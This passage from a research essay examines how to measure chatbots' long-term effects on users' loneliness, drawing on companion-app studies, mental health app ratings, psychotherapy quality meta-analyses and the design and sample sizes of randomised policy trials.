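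Drift could affect heavy users without lowering the average grade much. Suppose a chatbot complies 99% of the time in the first 30 replies of a conversation and 90% of the time after that. Someone who receives 300 replies would see about 3 lapses if they were spread evenly over ten conversations, and about 27 if they all came in one. If most users keep their conversations short, the overall rate stays close to 99%. OpenAI reports only one overall share for its long-conversation test, so readers can't tell whether the failures come mainly towards the end.

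Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a chatbot with memory can retain a mistaken assumption as easily as a useful preference. For example, it might record that a user's friends are unreliable after hearing about a single quarrel. Later replies could build on that assumption without breaking any rule, and a test that starts with an empty memory would miss the problem. Memory had few effects in the four-week British trial, but its participants had no long history with their chatbot.

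Exposure also rises if people increasingly turn to the chatbot for emotional support. The best data on this come from OpenAI. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support, in over 3 million conversations. They tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most of these users rarely or never showed such cues, and the frequency of cues generally stayed flat or fell. A small group showed them in more than half of their conversations, and some users showed them increasingly often.

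Both trends may be partly artificial. Users entered the group when they ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on a particular day, so some decline afterwards is unsurprising. Some of the lines fitted to individual users' noisy daily figures will also slope upwards by chance. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in users' lives caused the real increases. Still, emotional use probably grows in only a minority of users. In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab warn that averages across the platform may hide effects on a group this small.

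Finally, users can choose a style. Suppose a chatbot complies 99% of the time in its standard style and 80% in its warm style, and 90% of graded replies use the standard style. The average is then about 97%, as in the first example. But if attached users choose the warm style, each of them would have 104 lapses in 26 weeks rather than 15.6.

How often this happens is unknown. In the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, a small majority preferred the sycophantic chatbot. But Phang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in emotional cues between heavy users who had given ChatGPT custom instructions and those who hadn't. That is a weak test, since custom instructions can be about anything, including answer length.

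### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Studies that follow existing users for months can capture accumulated effects that short trials miss. But people in these studies choose how much to use a chatbot, so any link between use and loneliness may reflect confounding or *reverse causation*, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use.

Repeated surveys can at least show which change tends to come first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. At each survey, 26 to 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking company and asking for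 advice on life decisions. The average frequency of this use stayed about the same over the year.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more in this way tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Reverse causation is therefore a problem in this field, but it may not fully explain the link. Folk told 404 Media that changes in chatbot use seem to have only a small effect on loneliness, according to Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*.

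The result also depends on the measure. The study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a part of how people see themselves that changes slowly. She may be right, but one significant and one non-significant result don't establish that the two effects differ. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

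Confounding remains possible even with repeated surveys. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as moving house or a breakup, but a depression that deepened over eight months could still raise chatbot use in the first four months and isolation in the next four. They also had no record of the chatbots' replies. If participants had shared their conversations, the researchers could have graded the replies and checked whether isolation rose less after well-graded ones. At most about 650 people used chatbots socially at any one time, enough to detect a correlation of roughly 0.11 or more.

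Another survey study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found that students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. A model meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students failed to produce a solution, so part of the pattern could come from shy students who rely on chatbots and stay shy. Grading the replies would have helped to distinguish those that encouraged anxious students to face other people from those that only soothed them.

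### Companion users and their contact with people

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked directly for displacement among users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters and other personas. They surveyed 1,182 users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

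This fits the displacement found in the trial where people gave up AI, but the study can't establish the order of events. Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later (−0.03 SD for intensity of use, p = 0.51). The significant associations were indirect, through engagement at the second survey, and were only −0.02 to −0.03 SD. They therefore depend on a link between chatbot use and wellbeing measured at the same time, which would also appear if people turned to Character.AI after their lives got worse during the year.

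Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only at the second survey, so users who had always seen few people would look the same in these data as users who had withdrawn because of the chatbot. The abstract attributes the lower wellbeing mainly to less human contact, but the published coefficients suggest that contact accounts for only a quarter to a third of the association.

As a further check, Zhang and colleagues replaced later chatbot use with simulated values. The association with wellbeing weakened as the simulated values came closer to use at the first survey. Reverse causation would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if only recent use affects wellbeing. Heavier users were less likely to return for the second survey, and the researchers' statistical adjustment can't fully make up for the missing responses.

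The researchers didn't know whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during the study. Grading its replies regularly could have shown when any change happened. Users don't choose a sudden change that affects everyone, so comparing them before and after it avoids some of the problems of comparing heavy users with light ones.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares posts in an online community of Replika users before and after the company removed a feature, to test whether the change caused mourning and worse mental health. The company decided when to remove the feature, so users' existing loneliness can't explain the timing. But other events around the same date might have affected what people posted, and losing a valued feature differs from gradually receiving better replies.

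Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit to follow Replika users for longer. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected all their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these users on earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of poor mental health with three comparison groups: people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. Then they compared how each group's language had changed.

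Replika users' posts came to contain more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts did. The posts also expressed more grief and focused more on relationships. Matching on earlier posts makes the groups more alike, but it can't account for events that people never mentioned, such as a divorce.

The date of a first post is an awkward starting point because it may come months after someone starts using Replika. People may also begin posting because something has gone wrong. Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in February 2023, shortly after Yuan and colleagues' sample period began, and some users may have joined the forums to mourn it. If the totals include posts in Replika forums, joining a community that often discusses loneliness would also increase users' lonely language without making them lonelier.

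Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to an AI companion would be neither practical nor ethical. Guingrich and Graziano nevertheless did so for three weeks, though only with people willing to be assigned. The Reddit data have the advantage of covering people who chose Replika, for a full year afterwards, but they don't include Replika's replies. If those replies had been available and graded, the researchers could have tested whether distress increased more among users whose companion had discouraged them from seeing other people.

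Adding grades to any of these studies would not remove reverse causation, because users influence the replies they get. A person in distress writes messages that are harder to answer well. The grades of the replies they get may fall in March and their loneliness may rise in June because the same illness is getting worse. Researchers could compare people who sent similarly difficult messages, but the messages won't reveal everything about a person's circumstances.

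OpenAI already has much of what such a study requires. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers on users' conversations without anyone reading them, and linked the results to survey answers for about 400 users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional cues in their conversations. But OpenAI surveyed users only once and asked how they saw ChatGPT, so the data can't show whether anyone became lonelier. Automated grades and repeated questions about loneliness would fill these gaps, but the confounding would remain.

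### Grading conversations and histories

Several researchers want developers to evaluate more than single replies. Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They argue that a sample with no unacceptable replies doesn't show that a chatbot is safe for sustained use. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, but together they may make it harder for the user to consider another view. A grader would need to read the whole history, not just a single reply, to notice this.

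Anderson and colleagues also propose judging trajectories, along with delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. They would let users choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. A grader could then judge a challenging reply against what the user had asked for. But users could still choose a style that is bad for them, and those who most need a coach may choose a concierge.

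Turning a history into one score is hard because the score can depend on the history's length. If a grader fails any conversation that contains a lapse, a chatbot with 97% compliance per reply would pass 54% of conversations with 20 replies but only 5% of those with 100. Phang and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their classifiers, which flag a whole conversation if any message triggers them and so produce more false alarms in long conversations.

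Scoring the share of compliant replies avoids this bias, but it gives the same score to 15 lapses spread over half a year and 15 in one desperate night. Comparing the last third of a conversation with the first would detect drift but miss a chatbot that was bad throughout. A developer could calculate all of these scores, but would need data on users' loneliness to learn which scores predict it.

Li, Jiang and Liu note that even a complete chat history omits how users interpret the replies, what advice they get elsewhere and what else happens in their lives. The end of a history is especially hard to interpret. Of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached again, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. A researcher with only their chat logs could see that they had left, but not whether they had made friends, lost interest or moved to another app.

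Simulated users let a developer test long conversations before releasing a model, but they can't show how months of conversation affect real users' wellbeing. To simulate six months, the developer would have to assume how users respond to nudges towards other people. If the developer assumes that these nudges work, a chatbot that gives them will appear to reduce loneliness.

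## Quality ratings and outcomes in mental health apps and psychotherapy

Experts have scored therapy sessions since at least the 1980s and health apps for about a decade. Some researchers have compared these scores with what patients or users did afterwards. Their comparisons are the closest existing tests of whether a quality grade predicts benefit.

### What app raters score

People who choose a health app from a store have little information about its quality beyond its star rating. Stoyanov, Hides and colleagues (2015) developed the *Mobile App Rating Scale* (MARS) as a more reliable measure. Trained raters score 19 items from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent). Five items concern how engaging the app is, four how well it functions, three how it looks and seven the quality of its information. In *Commercially available mobile health applications for obesity across the lifespan*, a review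 of obesity apps, the two raters tried each app for at least 15 minutes before scoring it.

One MARS item rates the evidence that an app works, but raters can't always score it. *Review and Analysis of Existing Mobile Phone Apps to Support Heart Failure* left the item out because it found only 3 efficacy studies for 34 apps. An app can therefore get a high MARS score even if no one has tested whether it helps.

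Enlight, a later tool, comes closer to judging whether an app could help. *Examining Predictors of Real-World User Engagement with Self-Guided eHealth Interventions* (Baumel and Kane, 2018) describes its six quality scales. Four measure much the same things as MARS. "Therapeutic persuasiveness" covers techniques for changing behaviour, such as setting goals, breaking tasks into steps and giving feedback. "Therapeutic alliance" assesses whether the program conveys acceptance and hope. Raters with clinical experience score all six, so the "alliance" score is an expert's impression of the software, whereas psychotherapy researchers usually ask the patient to rate it.

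MARS and Enlight can agree closely. In *Mobile-based interventions for common mental disorders in youth*, their scores correlated at 0.94 across 15 apps. But *By the numbers* compared three organisations that publish expert app reviews, two of which use these tools, and found little agreement beyond chance (kappa of 0.15 to 0.23). Some of the disagreement may come from apps changing after they were reviewed, since the median review was 38 days old at one organisation and 776 days old at another.

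### App ratings and continued use

Three studies found so far compare expert ratings with how long people use an app or website. None compares MARS or Enlight scores with changes in users' symptoms.

The earliest study, which Baumel and Kane summarise, covered 30 web programs. Therapeutic persuasiveness was the most robust predictor of use, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.58. Baumel and Kane then compared anonymised usage data with Enlight ratings for 52 apps and 32 websites for mental health or healthy habits.

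| Rating | Time spent in app | Still using app after 30 days | Time spent on website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic alliance | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Therapeutic persuasiveness | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Content | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Usability | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Quality of research evidence | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Average stars on Google Play | 0.36 | 0.18 | – |

These correlations are respectable for an expert's impression, but the evidence for them is slightly weaker than it looks because the p-values match one-sided tests. In a two-sided test, the 0.33 correlation for websites would narrowly miss significance.

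Kaveladze, Wasil and colleagues, in *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps*, got a more discouraging result with MARS. Among 56 apps, higher scores correlated with more downloads (0.41) and more revenue (0.30). But in the 54 apps with retention data, neither the total score nor any subscale significantly predicted whether people were still using the app after 1, 7 or 30 days (−0.10 to 0.17). The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because this one used Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. In normally distributed data, a tau of 0.17 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. MARS also lacks the two Enlight scales that predicted use most consistently.

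Users' star ratings are a poor substitute for expert ratings. They correlated with MARS scores at 0.12 (not significant) in the study by Kaveladze and colleagues, and with overall quality ratings at 0.30 across the 69 apps in *Mobile Apps for Older Adults*. *Apps for Mental Health* nevertheless uses user ratings to measure an app's effectiveness.

Continued use is reasonable to predict for a self-help program, because the program can't help people who have stopped using it. Half of the apps Baumel and Kane studied averaged about five minutes of use a month or less. But for someone attached to a chatbot, continued use may be the problem. A rating that perfectly predicted 30-day retention would identify the chatbot people keep opening, which could be the most harmful one. Baumel and Kane caution that engagement is not the same as efficacy and that more engagement isn't always better.

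The trials needed for a better test exist. *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs* (2025) found that mental health apps improved outcomes by 0.43 SD on average compared with controls. Raters could score the apps in those trials and check whether better-rated ones had larger effects, if the tested versions still exist. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues did something similar with content in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*. They checked the apps from 169 trials, with 41,807 participants, for 34 elements of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Many elements were weakly to moderately associated with improvement in depression or anxiety. Their analysis compares whole interventions, as a developer needs to, but doesn't measure how well each app delivers its techniques.

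### Observers' ratings of therapists

Psychotherapy researchers have much better data on outcomes. In a typical study, trained raters listen to recorded sessions and score the therapist, and the researchers compare the scores with patients' symptoms at the end of treatment. *Adherence* is how much the therapist uses the treatment's prescribed methods, and *competence* is how skilfully the therapist uses them.

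*Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled this research and found that neither adherence nor competence scores significantly predicted improvement. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies. It also summarised two other meta-analyses, including one of children's therapy, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019). The table gives correlations with outcome.

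| Meta-analysis | Studies | Adherence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 36 studies of adults | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues (2014) | 7 studies of CBT | Not significant | 0.24, or 0.38 for depression |
| Collyer and colleagues | 29 samples of children and adolescents | 0.10 | Not significant |
| Power and colleagues, standard analyses | 37 samples for adherence, 32 for competence | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.17 |
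| Power and colleagues, analyses that allow for differences between therapists | 8 samples for adherence, 7 for competence | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

Adherence has a consistently poor record. The highest figure, 0.10, means that adherence accounts for about 1% of the variation in outcomes.

Therapist competence predicts outcomes somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.17. At that level, about 55% of patients whose therapists scored in the top half for competence would do better than the median patient, compared with 45% of other patients. The association was strongest in cognitive therapy and for anxiety, but negative in emotion-focused therapy and in treatment for addiction.

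Some therapists get better results than others because of qualities such as warmth, which are separate from the rated techniques. The last row of the table is an attempt to account for this. The correlation for competence drops to 0.03, but with only 517 patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21. That interval includes 0.17, so these studies don't establish that the association disappears. Power and colleagues also report correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 for "integrity", which combines adherence and competence, but these come from only four and three samples respectively, and the studies defined the term inconsistently.

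A more recent study of CBT in ordinary psychiatric clinics, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, also found no link between therapists' skill and patients' outcomes. The investigators concluded that their data did not support the idea that better technique would improve outcomes, according to ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes*.

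Competence may still be related to outcomes at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues in which competence had no linear effect, but the most competent 10% of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. These groups were small, so the result could be due to chance. If the finding is replicated, ratings could help identify bad therapists, even though they do little to distinguish average therapists from good ones.

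### Why a valid rating might barely correlate with outcomes

These correlations don't prove that technique is unimportant, because several other things could have kept them low.

Clinical trials train and supervise their therapists, so the therapists differ less than they would elsewhere. If u is the spread of ratings in the trial divided by the spread in ordinary practice, a correlation of r in ordinary practice becomes

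r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

in the trial. A correlation of 0.30 would fall to about 0.16 if the trial halved the spread. Power and colleagues think that the true association may be stronger in routine care for this reason. The negative result from psychiatric clinics counts against them, but only slightly, since the investigators saw a need for further competence training in only a few of the therapists.

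This problem is worse for a chatbot trained on the grade, because more of its replies pass. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail grade is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of replies that pass, so it falls from 0.50 when half of them pass to 0.17 when 97% do. If the correlation between a reply's grade and its benefit to the user were 0.30 when half the replies pass, it would fall to 0.11 at 97% and 0.06 at 99%, even if the difference in benefit between passing and failing replies stayed the same. A weak correlation among users of a newly trained chatbot is therefore poor evidence that better-graded replies don't help users more.

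Unreliable ratings also weaken correlations. In the studies that Power and colleagues pooled, raters scored only about a third of the sessions on average, and *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that raters need several sessions to judge competence reliably. Ratings also depend on the patient, since a cooperative patient makes it easier for a therapist to look skilled. If the competence scores had a reliability of 0.50 and the symptom scales 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.17 would imply a true one of about 0.27. But cooperative patients may also recover faster, which would create a correlation even if the therapist's skill had no effect.

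Good therapists adapt to their patients, which can hide the benefit of their techniques. Suppose that without a certain technique, one patient would finish treatment with a depression score of 16 and another with 24, and that each session using the technique lowers the final score by 2 points. If the therapist uses it in three sessions with the first patient and seven with the second, both finish with a score of 10. Use of the technique is then unrelated to the final score, although it helped both patients. Too much of a technique can also be harmful. Therapists may ignore what the patient needs if they follow a manual too rigidly, but they omit the treatment if they stray too far from it. If the best results lie in between, a straight-line correlation will not show that pattern.

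The same difficulty could arise with a chatbot's reminders about human company. One reminder might help a user who has been neglecting their friends, but a tenth might only be annoying. If a chatbot gives more reminders to users who are more isolated, the users who get the most will tend to be the loneliest, whether or not the reminders work.

Finally, the ratings may measure the wrong things. Power and colleagues point out that some early studies only counted certain therapist actions or used generic checklists of possible techniques, and that newer research has used more reliable scales of adherence and competence. Later reviews found higher correlations, which fits that explanation, but a correlation of 0.17 after decades of refinement means the ratings still only weakly predict who gets better.

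### The patient's view of the relationship

The *therapeutic alliance* is the working partnership between patient and therapist, including their agreement on goals. Evidence linking it to outcomes is stronger than the evidence for adherence. Flückiger (2018) reports that a better alliance was associated with better outcomes across more than 300 studies, regardless of who rated the alliance, and that this also held for therapy over the internet.

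A patient's rating of the alliance is a user rating, so its association with outcomes is a reason not to dismiss all such ratings. However, patients who are already feeling better may think more highly of their therapist as a result. If therapists who generally form stronger alliances get better results, training others to do so might help. But if the association exists only among patients of the same therapist, it might merely reflect which patients are easier to work with. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies of the therapist's part in the association had somewhat mixed findings.

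Studies of treatments that rely on software have found mixed results on whether patients' ratings of the therapeutic alliance predict improvement. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* found five studies that compared these ratings with outcomes. In one, the alliance predicted improvement when therapists combined sessions with software but not in ordinary face-to-face therapy. In another, ratings at six weeks predicted improvement face to face but not in the combined treatment. The most relevant study tested an internet program alongside patients' usual care. Patients who rated the alliance more highly after three weeks improved more, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had already improved, which makes it less likely that early improvement explains the whole association.

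### Chatbots built for therapy

Trials of therapeutic chatbots could directly test the link between quality ratings and outcomes, because many of them measure symptoms and keep transcripts. Few have measured the therapeutic alliance. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that most of the studies it reviewed measured satisfaction or usability instead.

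Two trials are exceptions. Heinz and colleagues found a moderate average alliance of about 3.6 on a five-point scale. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, by He and colleagues, reports a three-arm trial of a chatbot called XiaoE that measured both alliance and depression. XiaoE users reported a stronger alliance than people who read an e-book, as expected, since an e-book can't reply. No analysis found so far shows whether the participants with the strongest alliance in either trial had the largest fall in symptoms.

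Other studies of chatbot alliance did not measure whether symptoms changed. For *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 Wysa users within five days of installation. The average alliance score was 3.64, close to that in the trial by Heinz and colleagues. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked the app had probably dropped out. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa. Like the app studies, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* relates a rating to use. In its survey of people who used chatbots for mental health support, those who felt a stronger alliance used the chatbot more often but not for longer at a time.

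In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. If experts graded both chatbots' replies blind, researchers could compare the grades with changes in depression and wellbeing. With about 60 people per group, they would probably detect only differences between groups of about 0.5 SD or more.

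### From therapy sessions to ChatGPT's replies

OpenAI's automated grade for emotional reliance is closest to a measure of adherence, because a reply passes if it contains nothing the policy disallows. In psychotherapy, adherence is the rating with the worst record of predicting outcomes. OpenAI's clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, which is more like rating competence. If the comparison holds, the clinicians' figures deserve more weight than the automated ones, even though they showed a smaller improvement.

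Therapy is only a loose comparison because a therapy patient has sought help with a problem, and the outcome scale measures that problem. Someone who chats to ChatGPT about work and occasionally says they prefer it to their friends hasn't agreed to treatment and may not want to change. Most of their conversation falls outside the policy, whereas a therapist's technique can shape the whole hour. Raters of therapy usually hear a session and how the patient responds, while a reply grader sees one exchange. This suggests that a reply grade will predict outcomes less well than a competence rating does. However, chatbots can differ from one another far more than supervised therapists who follow the same manual, which could make reply grades more predictive.

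A strong alliance is harder to interpret outside treatment. In therapy, the bond serves an agreed goal and the sessions end. Beatty and colleagues found that Wysa's users scored the bond higher (3.98) than the alliance as a whole. With a general-purpose assistant, there may be no agreed goal, so the alliance is mostly a bond, and a high score could be an early sign of dependence. The relationship-seeking chatbot in the British trial made people feel more understood and attached without improving their health.

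The psychotherapy correlations are at the individual level, and researchers did not randomly assign therapists to be more or less competent, so the correlations can't establish what would happen if a developer improved every reply. If competence did cause better outcomes, even a correlation of 0.17 would be valuable, because raising competence by one standard deviation (SD) would improve outcomes by 0.17 SD, which is more than the fall in loneliness among ChatGPT users during two weeks without AI.

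## Testing response policies on live users

A developer can assign users to a response policy, whereas psychotherapy researchers can't easily assign therapists to be skilful or clumsy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed that a platform with over 10 million monthly users typically runs at least 10,000 such experiments a year.

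No published trial found so far has randomly assigned a live chatbot's ordinary users to different response policies and measured their loneliness or contact with people. Phang and colleagues analysed ordinary users' conversations but did not assign those users to experimental conditions, and the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had signed up to chat every day. OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before that work, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. A developer may have run such a trial since then without publishing it.

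### From assignment to analysis

To test whether a new policy leaves attached users less lonely after six months, a developer would first ask them about their loneliness and their contact with people. It would then randomly assign each account to one of two groups, called arms, which get either the old or the new policy. It would assign whole accounts because loneliness builds up over months, and randomizing each conversation separately would give every user a mixture of the two policies.

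The policy then has to stay the same while the model changes. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model may differ in warmth, memory or speed. Both arms should get each update on the same day, so that only the response policy differs between them. That could mean training and safety-testing two versions of every update. The developer should also grade a sample of replies from each arm every month, because an update could erase the difference between the policies without anyone noticing. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that change partway through as an unsolved problem in long experiments, because the result describes a sequence of versions and not the final one.

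The rest of the product can also adapt to a policy. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a short-video platform that reminded people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose and stayed higher, apparently because the recommendation algorithm learned from how people reacted. A chatbot that remembers its users, or that the developer retrains on their feedback, might undo a policy's effects in a similar way. A six-month trial could reveal this if the developer leaves memory on.

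After six months, both arms should get the same survey, with the same payment and reminders. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) shows that this is possible on a live platform. The platform switched off personalised recommendations for some users, and a survey of over 8,000 randomly chosen users found no difference in political attitudes between the arms. Users without personalisation spent 35% less time on the platform that month. A survey that appeared only inside the app could easily have missed more of them than of the other users, so a chatbot developer should also email the survey to people who have stopped using the product.

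Uneven non-response can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the two policies leave users equally lonely and the developer emails a survey to 1,000 people in each arm. Under the old policy 400 answer, but under the new one only 370 do, because 30 users who felt rebuffed ignore the email. If those 30 are on average 0.8 SD lonelier than the other 370, the new policy will appear to reduce loneliness by 0.06 SD.

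Statisticians can check how much this might distort the result by removing the 30 loneliest of the 400 respondents, then putting them back and removing the 30 least lonely. The two results give a range for the effect, assuming the new policy made nobody more likely to answer. Here the range would be about 0.3 SD wide, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. A gap of three percentage points in response rates is enough to cause this, so money is probably better spent on reminders than on statistical corrections.

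The main analysis should include everyone who answered, grouped by the arm the developer assigned them to, even if they hardly used the chatbot or left after a week. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed this rule in a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. Leaving out people who quit would undo the randomisation, because the two policies may drive away different sorts of people.

### Holdouts, rival products and spillover

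If the developer launches the new policy before the trial ends, it can keep a small random group, called a *long-term holdout*, on the old one. Most online experiments last between three days and three months, but Sigerson and colleagues identify at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more.

Those longer tests occasionally reversed the early result. Facebook gave a random group a version of its feed with fewer checks on quality, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than the comparison group's. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and exaggerated in the literature, but they named changes to content quality as an exception.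 Making a chatbot less flattering seems closer to those changes than to most product tweaks. All these results concern activity, though, and nobody knows how often effects on loneliness reverse.

Users may also move to a rival chatbot. Zhao and colleagues could block other assistants because participants had agreed to give up AI, but a developer testing a policy can't. If users who dislike the new policy switch to a companion app and become lonelier there, the analysis should include that effect, because it would also occur after a launch. The survey therefore needs questions about other chatbots.

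People with two accounts may get both policies. If one in five people in each arm mainly experienced the other arm's policy, a true effect of 0.10 SD would appear as 0.06 SD.

Spillover between users can also hide an effect. If the new policy prompts someone to ring a friend in the other arm, both may become less lonely, and the difference between the arms will understate the benefit. Assigning whole towns to one policy or the other would reduce this problem, but people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. With 100 users per town and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the trial would need about twice as many people as one that assigned users individually. That seems hard to justify for a trial of attached users, who are rare and will seldom know one another. Asking participants whether their friends use the same chatbot would be an easier way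 to check for spillover.

### How many users the trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the sample.

| Average effect on loneliness | People who must answer in each arm |
|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |
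| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 0.0003 SD | 174 million |

An effect of 0.10 SD is a reasonable target. Two weeks without AI had an effect of about that size, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, used a standardised coefficient of 0.10 as its smallest effect of interest. A real effect could be smaller. In the Flourish trial, loneliness declined faster among app users, with a standardised coefficient of only 0.03, although a coefficient for a trend over time isn't strictly comparable with a difference at the end of a trial.

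The last row is for a trial that enrols every user. If a policy reduces loneliness by 0.20 SD, but only among the 0.15% of users who show signs of attachment, the average effect is 0.20 × 0.0015 = 0.0003 SD. Detecting that would take 348 million survey answers across the two arms, and even a slight difference between the arms in who answered would bias the result by more than the effect itself.

The developer should therefore enrol people who have already shown signs of emotional reliance. If everyone enrolled were emotionally reliant, 390 people per arm would be enough. But detectors make mistakes, and each wrongly enrolled user who can't benefit reduces the average effect. If half of those enrolled are reliant, the average effect is 0.10 SD and the trial needs 1,570 people per arm. If only one in ten is reliant, the trial needs about 39,000 per arm. A short questionnaire before assignment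 could cheaply screen out false positives.

The signs of attachment must come from before assignment, because the policy can change what users write. Suppose each arm contains 500 mildly attached users, who are 0.5 SD lonelier than average, and 500 strongly attached users, who are 1.5 SD lonelier. The new policy leads 300 of the mildly attached users to stop writing affectionate messages but changes nobody's loneliness. If the developer flags users by the messages they write after assignment, the flagged users will be 1.0 SD lonelier than average under the old policy and 1.21 SD lonelier under the new one. The new policy would look harmful only because 300 of the less lonely users were no longer flagged.

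The numbers in the table are for completed surveys. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI, 37% of participants completed a second survey after about a year. At that rate, getting 1,570 completed surveys per arm would require starting with about 4,230 people per arm. If one in 20 people invited agreed to take part, the developer would have to invite about 170,000 people across both arms, roughly 14% of those who show possible signs of attachment in a given week.

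Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would reduce the required sample. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the sample is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.70 would reduce it from 1,570 to about 800. For a company of OpenAI's size, the main obstacles to such a trial are time, consent and willingness.

### Predicting a later effect from early measures

A developer that can't wait a year might predict the one-year effect from measures taken after a month. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several such measures. The method uses data from the experiment, which include the early measures but not the long-term outcome, and a second dataset that follows people long enough to observe that outcome. The second dataset needn't include the treatment.

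The researcher uses the second set to learn a rule that predicts the outcome Y from the early measures S and people's initial characteristics X. This prediction is the *surrogate index*:

μ(s, x) = average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

The researcher then applies the rule to everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction in the treated arm minus the average in the control arm. With a linear rule, this means multiplying each early effect by its weight and adding the results, as in this invented example.

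| Measure after one month | Effect of new policy | Weight in predicting loneliness after a year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.05 SD | 0.60 | −0.030 SD |
| Minutes of use a day | +3 | 0.004 | +0.012 SD |
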